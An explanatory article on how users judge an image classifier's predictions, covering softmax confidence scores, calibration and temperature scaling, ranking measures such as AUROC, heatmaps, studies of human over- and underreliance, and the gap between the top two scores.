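# Confidence Scores and Heatmaps as Aids to Judging an Image Classifier's Predictions

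## What the user is shown and what the user must decide

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled photographs. Even good ones mislabel some pictures, so the user must decide whether to accept the label for each picture.

Designers commonly help users judge a prediction in one of two ways. They can show a confidence score beside the label, which is a number for how strongly the network's output favours that label over the others. Or they can lay a heatmap over the picture, colouring the pixels that counted for or against the label. A heatmap looks more like a reason than a number does, but whether it helps users catch more mistakes is a separate question that researchers can test.

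### One photograph, four displays

Suppose a classifier with only three labels, lorikeet, bee eater and toucan, is given a photograph of a small, brightly coloured bird. The network passes the pixels through its layers and outputs one raw number, called a logit, for each label. A logit has no unit and can be any number, positive or negative. In this example, the logits are 5 for lorikeet, 4 for bee eater and 1 for toucan.

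A formula called softmax turns these into confidence scores. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$ and $p_k$ its score. For the bird, the three exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 2.7, which sum to 205.7. Dividing each by this total gives 0.72 for lorikeet, 0.27 for bee eater and 0.01 for toucan. The scores always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the labels keep the order they had by logit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the prediction as the label with the largest logit and its confidence as the largest softmax score. Lorikeet's 0.72 is its share of the total of the exponentials. It equals a 72% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the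 frequency of correct answers.

The simplest display shows only the top-1 prediction, which is the label with the highest score, such as "lorikeet". Another display adds the score, as in "lorikeet, 0.72". A ranked list also includes lower-scoring labels, as in "lorikeet 0.72, bee eater 0.27, toucan 0.01", so the user can see that bee eater has nearly all of the remaining 0.28.

The user sees a heatmap as a translucent layer of colour over the photograph. The bird's head and breast might be red, the wings yellow, and the branch and leaves behind them blue. Red marks the pixels that counted most towards "lorikeet", according to a method such as Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients and activations of the network's last convolutional layer. Each heatmap is for one label, so the same photograph has another heatmap for "bee eater", which the user doesn't see if the display explains only the top-1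 prediction. The user must decide from the pattern of colours whether to accept the prediction, with no obvious cut-off to go by.

### Accepting and rejecting

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, describe the general setting, in which a user sees an image, a model's prediction and an explanation, and judges whether the prediction is correct. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, turned this into a yes-or-no task. Participants first read a short definition of the predicted label and looked at three sample photographs of that category. Then they saw the test image with the predicted label, its confidence score and, in some groups, a heatmap or another visual aid, and answered whether the label was right. Participants who answered "no" did not have to name the correct label.

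Each decision to accept or reject a prediction has four possible outcomes. Accepting a correct prediction and rejecting a wrong one are both good decisions. Accepting a wrong prediction is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. Accuracy counts these two errors equally, though in some settings, such as a clinic, one may do far more harm than the other.

Users' acceptance of predictions is not a reliable sign that a display works. In an invented example, three users each judge the same 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

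| User | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 72 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 75 | 89 |
| Clara | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75 | 65 |

Anna accepts every prediction, so her decisions are correct exactly when the classifier is, and her 80 correct decisions match its accuracy. Ben and Clara both accept 75 predictions, but Ben makes 24 more correct decisions than Clara because most of the predictions he rejects are wrong, while she rejects a quarter of the correct predictions and a quarter of the wrong ones.

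Now suppose that a new display makes people accept everything. Clara rises from 65 to 80 without having become any better at spotting a mistake, while Ben loses nine points. In general, a user who accepts a share $a$ of predictions regardless of whether they are right, from a classifier with accuracy $p$, can expect to be correct at the rate

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p)$$

When $p$ is above one half, this accuracy rises with $a$, so users score higher just by agreeing more often. When exactly half of the predictions are wrong, it stays at 50% however often the user agrees. The experimenter's choice of how many wrong predictions to include therefore strongly affects whether a display that is merely persuasive appears helpful.

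Clara's kind of improvement has occurred in practice. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reinterprets an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Explanations and other aids raised people's accuracy, but they also made people accept more of the model's predictions, both right and wrong.

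### Three measurements called trust

Much of this research is about "trust", a word that covers three different measurements: how far people say they trust the system on a questionnaire, how often they accept its predictions, and how many of the final decisions are correct.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argues for distinguishing trust from reliance. People may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them, and they may have to rely on a system they distrust. Zhang and colleagues did not use such ratings because earlier work had found them a poor guide to behaviour.

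Acceptance can be measured in two ways. The agreement percentage is the share of all cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's prediction, including those in which the person would have given the same answer unaided. The switch percentage is used in experiments where people answer before seeing the prediction. It is the share of disagreements in which the person then switched to the AI's answer. Zhang and colleagues regard it as the stricter measure, but it can't be used in the yes-or-no task on images, because participants already know the predicted label when they see the test image and so give no first answer. Experiments with that task can measure acceptance, accuracy and the two kinds of error, but not how often the display changed someone's mind.

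Confidence scores can also change how often people accept a model's answer without making their decisions more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues had people guess from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, those who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when the confidence was high, but their final accuracy did not measurably improve.

Overreliance and underreliance can occur together in the same group of people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on matters ranging from skin lesions to deepfake videos. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, people took up correct advice in 34% of cases and resisted wrong advice in 80%. They followed wrong advice 20% of the time and correct advice only 34% of the time, so most of their apparent good judgement was a general reluctance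 to change an answer. Berger and colleagues therefore distinguish a person's overall willingness to follow advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad. A display that raised both rates of following advice by ten points would increase the willingness but leave the ability roughly unchanged, so a useful display has to widen the 14-point gap between the two rates.

Kim and colleagues made the same separation using two tasks. In the first, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and reported how confident they were that it was correct. In the second, they saw four predictions for one image, each with an explanation but with the label names hidden, and had to pick the correct one. Only the second task tests whether explanations help people distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones.

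### What the score can do with nobody looking

Anna's strategy could be carried out without a person. So could a slightly more sophisticated one, which accepts every prediction whose confidence score reaches a fixed threshold and rejects the rest. The accuracy of this threshold rule is the AI-only baseline. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes using a classifier's own score to decide whether to trust it as the standard approach, and proposes an alternative score.

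Nguyen and colleagues tested the baseline rule, which accepts a prediction when the network's confidence reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. They used ResNet-34, a network that correctly labels about 73% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on around 50,000 images. At 0.05, the rule accepts almost everything and makes the correct decision 73.40% of the time, close to the network's own accuracy. As the threshold rises, the rule at first rejects more wrong predictions than right ones, so its accuracy climbs to 77.75% at 0.30 and peaks at 80.79% at 0.55. Beyond that, it rejects too many right predictions, and its accuracy falls to 64.83% at 0.95. When the network sorted photographs of dogs into 120 breeds, the rule's accuracy peaked at 81.14%, at a threshold of 0.50.

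The rule, which takes one line of code, works because correct predictions tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. The scores need not be calibrated, since whoever sets the threshold can tune it on labelled images. On ImageNet, the rule raises the share of correct decisions by about seven percentage points over accepting every prediction. A person who used some display and decided correctly on 78% of the same images would have done better than Anna but worse than the rule.

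Many experiments have skipped this comparison. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tabulated earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy, and in every one the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, for example, people alone were 51.1% accurate, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues ask for complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the same minimum as the better of always following the person and always following the AI. For accept-or-reject decisions, the threshold rule is harder to beat than always following the AI, because it already uses the score.

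A display that falls short of the baseline can still be useful. Berger and colleagues point out that law and ethics often require a human decision-maker. In those cases the rule is not an option, and the practical choice is between displays. But anyone who claims that a display makes it worth involving a person for the sake of accuracy has to show a result above the baseline.

### The question between the two displays

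Several experiments include a third display, the nearest-neighbour explanation. It shows the training images of the predicted class that the network treats as most similar to the input. Nguyen and colleagues showed three such images. If the predicted label is "lorikeet" and the three lorikeets shown look nothing like the bird in the photograph, the user has a reason to reject the label.

A heatmap or confidence score might help real users notice something they would otherwise have missed, even if neither would help an ideal user. In a footnote to their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues observe that an explanation is only a garbled version of the image and the prediction, so it cannot change the choice of a perfectly rational person who already has both. The same reasoning seems to apply to the confidence score, which the network also computes from the image. That ideal person, unlike real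 users, knows how often the classifier errs on pictures exactly like this one.

Whether users can learn anything about a prediction's correctness from a heatmap that they can't learn from the score, or the reverse, is an empirical question. Nguyen and colleagues gave every participant the score, so their experiment could measure what a heatmap adds to a score but not what a score adds to a heatmap. Zhang and colleagues showed some participants an explanation instead of the score, but it was a bar chart of how much each census attribute had contributed, and only nine people saw it.

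## Confidence as a comparative score, not a probability of being right

The score of 0.72 for "lorikeet" in the earlier example is computed from three logits, without any record of how often the network has been right. In *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) call softmax outputs pseudo-probabilities because they sum to 1 but may be unrelated to the real chance that a label is correct. They would rather drop the word "confidence" because it has no mathematical meaning here.

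### What softmax discards

Adding 100 to each of the bird's logits, so that 5, 4 and 1 become 105, 104 and 101, leaves all three scores unchanged. Every exponential grows by the same factor, $e^{100}$, and the factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. A rearranged formula for the top score makes this easier to see:

$$p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}}$$

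The confidence score depends only on how far the top label's logit is above the others. Lorikeet's logit is 1 above bee eater's and 4 above toucan's, which gives lorikeet a score of 0.72 whatever the general level of the logits, because softmax discards that level. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that softmax is not invertible, so nobody can recover the original logits from the scores.

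Losing the overall level of the logits can matter. Suppose someone gives the same classifier a photograph of a red and green teapot, and the logits are 2 for lorikeet, −2 for bee eater and −3 for toucan. Lorikeet's logit is much lower than it was for the bird, but its leads over the other labels are larger, so its score is 0.98. The classifier has no label for teapots and can't answer "none of these", so some label has to come first, and the score measures only how far ahead that label is.

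The score also depends on which labels are on the list. If the designers had left out bee eater and the other two logits had stayed the same, lorikeet would score 0.98 instead of 0.72. If they had added a fourth label, sunbird, and it also had a logit of 5, lorikeet and sunbird would score 0.42 each. The photograph and lorikeet's logit are the same in all three cases.

With three labels, the top score can't fall below 1/3. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the minimum is 0.001, so a classifier could in principle respond to an unlisted object by giving every label a low score. But neither softmax nor ordinary training, in which every picture belongs to one of the listed categories, guarantees that it will.

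### Calibration and how to measure it

A user who wants to read 0.72 as a 72% chance needs calibrated scores. Guo and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Of all the predictions with a score of 0.8, 80% should be correct, and likewise for every other score. The condition is about groups of predictions, so it makes no sense to ask whether one prediction by itself is calibrated. It also depends on the pictures. A classifier may be calibrated on sharp photographs and badly miscalibrated on blurred ones.

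This definition covers only the top-1 prediction, which is enough for an accept-or-reject decision but not for a ranked list. Gupta and colleagues use a version that applies to each label separately, so that 27% of all images that score 0.27 for "bee eater" show bee eaters. They mention medical diagnosis, where a doctor may want a reliable figure for an unlikely disease.

Scores are continuous, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same one, and researchers can't check the condition score by score. Instead they sort the predictions into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, with larger bins counting for more:

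$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, acc is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average score. In an invented example, 1,000 predictions fall into three bins.

| Scores in the bin | Predictions | Average score | Share correct | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
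|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the middle bin, the scores average 0.86 but only 150 of the 200 predictions are right, a difference of 0.11. Since the bin holds a fifth of all predictions, it contributes 0.022 to the total ECE of 0.047, or 4.7%.

The result depends on where the bin edges fall, which Gupta and colleagues regard as a serious weakness. Suppose 100 predictions have an average score of 0.82 and 72 are right, while another 100 have an average score of 0.88 and 98 are right. In separate bins, each group is off by 0.10. In a shared bin, the average score is 0.85 and 170 of the 200 predictions are right, so the measured error is zero. Their own measure uses no bins. With the predictions sorted by score, it is the largest difference between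 the running total of the scores and the running total of correct answers, divided by the number of predictions.

Whatever the measure, a classifier can be calibrated and still be useless. Gupta and colleagues describe one that ignores the image and always outputs each category's frequency. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (Oberman, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about a model that attaches its average accuracy to every prediction. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its scores can't distinguish one prediction from another.

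### Ranking ability

Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a score of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user choose which predictions to reject. A second classifier, also right 70% of the time, gives 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.95 to every wrong one. A user who rejects everything below 0.97 accepts all the correct predictions and none of the wrong ones. Yet the second classifier is badly miscalibrated, with an average score of 0.978 against an accuracy of 0.70. If both scores fall into the same bin, its ECE is 0.278.

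The usual measure of ranking ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The first classifier has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second has an AUROC of 1, which is perfect.

Most classifiers are in between. If three correct predictions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The correct prediction has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Squaring all five scores would change the calibration but not their order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.83. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023)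 points out that psychologists have long used an equivalent measure to study how well people judge their own answers.

Galil and colleagues also give an example in which the less accurate model is easier to use safely. Two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a score of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to its correct predictions and 0.4 to its wrong ones. An investor who ignores every prediction with a score of 0.4 never loses money with model B. Model A offers more opportunities to invest, but each carries a 5% risk of error, and a score that never varies can't help the investor avoid the errors. Model A has the better ECE even though model B has the better AUROC.

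AUROC also has a limitation, because it doesn't account for how many mistakes the classifier makes. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn that a classifier can get a higher AUROC by making additional mistakes that are easy to spot. They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which also takes accuracy into account. Coverage is the share of predictions whose confidence scores reach the threshold, and risk is the error rate among them. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, so lower is better.

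Galil and colleagues plot such a curve for a network that sorts the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. At full coverage the network is wrong about 5% of the time, but if the threshold rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of the images, the error rate on the rest is only about 0.5%. They also compare two ImageNet classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL is more accurate overall, but no threshold on its scores selects a set of predictions that is more than 95% correct. The other, a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, is more than 95% correct at every coverage below one half. Someone who plans to check the doubtful cases by hand might well prefer the Vision Transformer, although it makes more mistakes overall.

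### Cut-offs and odds

Jaeger and colleagues argue that filtering predictions only requires scores that rank them well, as long as nobody interprets the raw numbers. The threshold rule of Nguyen and colleagues is one example. They looked for the cut-off that gave the most correct decisions, but an operator with labelled validation images can also set it so that 5% of the accepted predictions are wrong, or so that the filter rejects 20% of the cases.

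A cut-off chosen in this way is reliable only for images similar to those used to choose it. Jaeger and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, aiming to keep the error rate among accepted predictions to 15%. Their scores came from ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates whether the classifier is right. The cut-offs from the validation images worked well on new images of the same kind, but as the researchers corrupted the images more severely, the error rate began to exceed the target. It is not clear that calibrating the scores on the original images would have prevented this. Jaeger and colleagues ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from knowing that a classifier's ECE is 0.11, and it is hard to see what that guarantee would be.

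Calibration matters when someone reads "80%" as the chance that a label is right. If accepting a wrong label is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, accepting makes sense only when the label has more than a 90% chance of being right. When the relative harm of the two errors is fixed, the operator can find the best cut-off on validation data, even if the scores are not calibrated. When it varies from case to case, or the user wants to weigh the score against other evidence, the score has to match the actual chance of being right. Someone who sees "lorikeet, 0.72" for a single photograph also needs a calibrated score, because good ranking is of little use without the scores of other photographs.

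Measuring how often predictions with similar scores were right takes little work and gives such a person a meaningful number. Oberman and colleagues did this for ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 78.3%. They sorted its predictions into equally large bins by softmax score, using half of the test images to set the bins and the other half to check them. In the top bin, 99.5% of predictions were correct, and in the bottom bin, 21.1%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.69%. A display could therefore replace the score with a sentence such as "predictions with scores like this one were right 21% of the time". However, these frequencies apply only to the top-1 prediction, so the lower-ranked labels would have no number.

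### Comparing labels and comparing images

Confidence scores can rank classes within one photograph, such as lorikeet above bee eater. They can also rank photographs, such as a bird with a top score of 0.93 above one with 0.72, and every threshold relies on this second ranking. Temperature scaling, the most popular fix for miscalibrated scores, keeps the order of classes within each photograph but can change the order of the photographs.

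The method divides all the logits by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 shrinks the leads and lowers the top score, which approaches 1 divided by the number of labels as $T$ grows. A temperature below 1 does the opposite. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ on labelled validation images by maximising the probability that the adjusted scores assign to the correct labels, which takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is exactly one best temperature if the classifier mislabels at least one of those images. If it labels them all correctly, perhaps because there are too few images, the procedure drives $T$ towards zero and makes the scores more extreme. Forbidding temperatures below 1 is a simple safeguard.

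Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, so it preserves the order of the labels within each image, and therefore the top-1 prediction and the classifier's accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro show that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

The order of the images is a separate question. Suppose a classifier with ten labels processes two images. Image A has one serious rival label, and its other eight labels have scores close enough to zero to ignore. Image B has nine weak rival labels.

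| Image | Top score at T = 1 | Rivals at T = 1 | Top score at T = 2 | Rivals at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | one at 0.31 | 0.60 | one at 0.40 |
| B | 0.93 | nine at about 0.008 each | 0.55 | nine at about 0.05 each |

A temperature of 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of every score and then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Taking the square root raises 0.31 to 0.56, which is less than double, but raises 0.008 to about 0.09, which is more than ten times as much. B has nine other classes with a score of 0.008, and after rescaling, their combined increase puts its top score below A's. Both images keep their predicted labels, but a threshold of 0.58 would now accept A and reject B.

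With three or more labels, changing the temperature can reverse which of two images has the higher top score. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a three-label example in which a temperature of 3 changes two images' top scores from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428. This can't happen with two labels, because the top score then depends only on how far one label's raw score leads the other's. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four labels. From most to least confident, the images rank A, B, C at the original temperature, B, A, C at 0.3, and A, C, B at 3.

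Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC, often by a lot. But *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models, temperature scaling lowered the ECE but brought the ranking no closer to a perfect one. Combining several independently trained networks improved both the ECE and the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* argues on theoretical grounds that temperature scaling's benefit to the ranking is limited to images whose top scores happen to tie at the chosen temperature, a vanishingly small set. That seems too strict, because any two images whose top scores tie at a value of $T$ between 1 and the chosen temperature will usually have swapped places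 in the ranking at the chosen temperature.

The number of labels may explain part of the conflict, since images can differ far more in how many weak rival labels they have when there are 1,000 labels. Rounding may also contribute. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high softmax scores are rounded to exactly 1, and the order among those images is lost. Jaeger and colleagues found that this was common for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 even at the standard 32-bit precision, where AUROC was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% at 64 bits. Applying a temperature before softmax keeps more of the scores away from 1, which may explain some of the gains on ImageNet.

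### Overconfidence since 2017

The belief that neural networks are overconfident comes largely from Guo and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the average score of LeNet, a small, older network, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average score was much higher than its accuracy, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%. ResNet-152 had an ECE of 5.5% on ImageNet, and a network trained on 200 species of birds had an ECE of 9.2%. Temperature scaling reduced all three errors to below 2%.

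Guo and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards a network for raising the score of the correct label. Once the network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, pushing the scores closer to 1 still increases this reward. Larger networks have more capacity to do this, and in these experiments ECE rose with both depth and width. Accuracy did not fall as a result, and in one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images dropped from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

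In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer and colleagues found no general trend toward greater overconfidence in more accurate classifiers. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which lack the convolutional layers of a ResNet, were highly accurate and among the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of training data did not fully explain the differences in calibration between model families, which suggested that architecture was a major cause.

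Galil and colleagues' larger survey supports this. As models grow, calibration gets worse in some families of networks and improves in others, and ranking ability can move in the opposite direction. Larger models in the DLA family have worse ECE but better AUROC, and the reverse is true in the XCiT family. Distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's outputs, improved both measures more than any other training method they compared. Temperature scaling sometimes made ECE worse.

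Mattei and Loureiro (2026) still describe the probabilities of neural classifiers as generally overconfident, but they are summarising earlier work, not reporting new measurements. An unfamiliar classifier may well be overconfident, but neither its accuracy nor its age is a good guide to how much, so its operator has to measure the gap between its confidence and its accuracy on labelled images.

### Plain softmax against more elaborate scores

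Because softmax scores have these defects, researchers have proposed many replacements. Jaeger and colleagues compared several of them on six image collections, including animals photographed by automatic cameras, tissue samples and house numbers. They tested each method on familiar images and on several kinds of unfamiliar ones: corrupted images, new varieties of a known category, and objects outside the classifier's categories.

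None of the replacements did better than softmax across this whole range. ConfidNet, for example, had a slightly lower AURC than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, but more than twice the AURC of plain softmax on the animal photographs. Either the plain softmax score or its average over 50 slightly randomised passes through the network was the best or close to the best everywhere except on new categories.

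Two of the alternatives are meant to recover what softmax discards. One uses the largest logit, which would rank the bird (5) above the teapot (2). The other, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. The table gives some results for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 (or, in the second column, on broader categories made from it). The figures are AURC, expressed as errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds.

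| Score | Familiar images | New varieties of a known category | Corrupted images | New categories (from CIFAR-10) | New categories (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 |
| Largest logit | 23.5 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 226 | 452 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 |

The figures are comparable only within a column. The figures for new categories are high for every method partly because these tests contain more unlisted objects than listed ones, and any label for an unlisted object is wrong. The largest logit does slightly better than softmax in that column, as expected if the general level of the logits helps separate listed objects from unlisted ones. But it does worse in the other three columns, where the correct label is available and the comparison between labels is what matters.

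The trust score of Jiang and colleagues is a ratio of two distances. It divides the distance from the image to the nearest training images of any other class by the distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class. If the nearest lorikeet is 2 units away and the nearest bird of another kind is 6 units away, the trust score for "lorikeet" is 3. Before measuring, the method discards training images that are atypical of their class. Jiang and colleagues reported that in many situations the trust score identified correct and wrong predictions more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did.

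The trust score is comparative too, but it treats unfamiliar images differently from softmax. If an image is very far from all the training images, the two distances are both large and nearly equal, so their ratio is close to 1 and the trust score is low. But this depends on how the method measures distance. If the network represents the teapot much like a lorikeet, the teapot will be close to the lorikeets and its trust score will be high. Jaeger and colleagues didn't include the trust score in their benchmark, and the mixed results for the Mahalanobis distance are a reason not to assume the trust score would have beaten softmax there.

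### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023) lists confidence on novel data among the main reasons people can't simply trust these models. It also describes one way such confidence can arise. If most of the cars in the training photographs are on highways, a network can learn to use the highway as evidence for "car", and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Such a network could give "car" a high score for almost anything on a highway.

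Temperature scaling doesn't solve this problem, because a temperature tuned on one set of images may not suit another. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) took temperatures tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied them to harder collections. On ImageNet-A, which consists of unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, the tuned temperature made every model worse. On ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted images, it made a ResNet worse. On ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside the list of labels, it improved the separation of these from ordinary images by less than 2%. These results are compatible with the finding of Minderer and colleagues that the best recent models stay well calibrated when the images change. A model can be well calibrated on new images without a temperature, and adding one tuned on other images can make its calibration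 worse.

Adversarial images are a harder case because someone has altered them to mislead the classifier, often in ways that people can't see. The attacker looks for small changes to the pixels that raise the logit of a wrong label. If such changes raised bee eater's logit for the bird from 4 to 10, "bee eater" would become the top-1 prediction with a score of 0.99. Softmax computes the score from the logits that the attacker has manipulated, so the score doesn't help detect the error. The threshold of 0.55 that worked best for Nguyen and colleagues on ordinary photographs would accept this prediction, even though it would reject many mistakes on unaltered images.

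## The gap between the first and second predictions

A person who sees only "lorikeet, 0.72" can't tell whether the other 0.28 belongs to one strong alternative or is spread across hundreds of weak ones. A ranked list of scores shows this, and its simplest summary is the gap, the highest score minus the second-highest. In *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) call this gap the margin and list it as a basic measure of a classifier's confidence, along with the top score and the entropy.

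### Gap, ratio and entropy

If $p_1$ is the highest score and $p_2$ the second-highest, the gap is $p_1 - p_2$. Dividing the two scores instead of subtracting them gives the ratio, $p_1 / p_2$. The entropy takes in every score on the list:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of the scores is 0 when one label has the whole score and largest when all the labels have equal scores. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is 4 when four labels score 0.25 each. For the bird, the gap between the top two scores is 0.721 − 0.265, or about 0.46, and their ratio is 2.7. The entropy is 0.65, or about 1.9 effective labels.

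The ratio has a simple connection to the logits. Softmax divides every exponential by the same total, and in the ratio this total cancels:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{e^{z_1}/\sum_j e^{z_j}}{e^{z_2}/\sum_j e^{z_j}} = e^{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = z_1 - z_2$$

The logarithm of the ratio is therefore the difference between the two logits, and no other label affects it. The gap between the two probabilities also depends on the other labels. Suppose the designers add ten more birds to the list and each gets a logit of 3. The probability of lorikeet falls from 0.72 to 0.37 and that of bee eater from 0.27 to 0.13, so the gap halves to 0.23. The ratio is still 2.7 because their logits are still 5 and 4.

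How much information the gap can add depends on the top score. If the top score is 0.90, the runner-up can have at most 0.10, so the gap is between 0.80 and 0.90 and adds little. With only two labels, the gap is always twice the top score minus 1, so it adds nothing. The gap is most informative when there are many labels and the top score is below about one half.

### Two photographs with a top score of 0.45

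Suppose a classifier with many labels processes a photograph of a dog and a blurred photograph of something on a shelf. For the dog, it gives 0.45 to "Siberian husky", 0.44 to "malamute" and 0.01 to each of eleven other labels. For the object on the shelf, it gives 0.45 to "vase", 0.06 to "pitcher" and 0.01 to each of 49 other labels.

| Photograph | Top score | Second score | Gap | Ratio | Entropy | Effective number of labels |
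|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Vase | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 7.5 | 2.78 | 16 |

If the scores are calibrated for every label, "vase" and "husky" are equally safe predictions because each has a 45% chance of being right, even though the gap makes "vase" look safer and the entropy makes "husky" look safer. A user who only has to accept or reject the label, and for whom accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a right one, should reject both.

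The second prediction helps the user decide what to do next. There is an 89% chance that the dog is either a husky or a malamute, and if "husky" is wrong, "malamute" is right 80% of the time (0.44 out of the remaining 0.55). It therefore makes sense to look for features that distinguish the two breeds, such as eye colour, or to compare the heatmaps for the two labels. In the vase example, "pitcher" is right only 11% of the time when "vase" is wrong, so the user would do better to look at the photograph afresh or ask for a sharper one.

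All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated. If the classifier regularly scores labels too high when they have no real chance of being correct, the score for "vase" should be higher than 0.45, and the large gap between the top two scores is a sign of that.

### Small gaps with right answers, large gaps with wrong ones

The husky's gap of 0.01 is harmless to someone sorting holiday photographs into dogs and cats, because both leading labels are dogs, but it is serious for a breeder checking a pedigree. How much a small gap matters depends on the consequences of confusing the two labels. When the breed doesn't matter, the designer can add the scores of all the dog breeds and show the total.

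The gap can be small for a photograph of a dog on a sofa even when the classifier doesn't confuse the two objects. If the logits for "dog" and "sofa" are both 9 and the rest are far lower, each label scores about 0.50, because softmax makes the scores for all labels add up to 1. Someone who rejects "dog" because of the small gap would be discarding a correct label.

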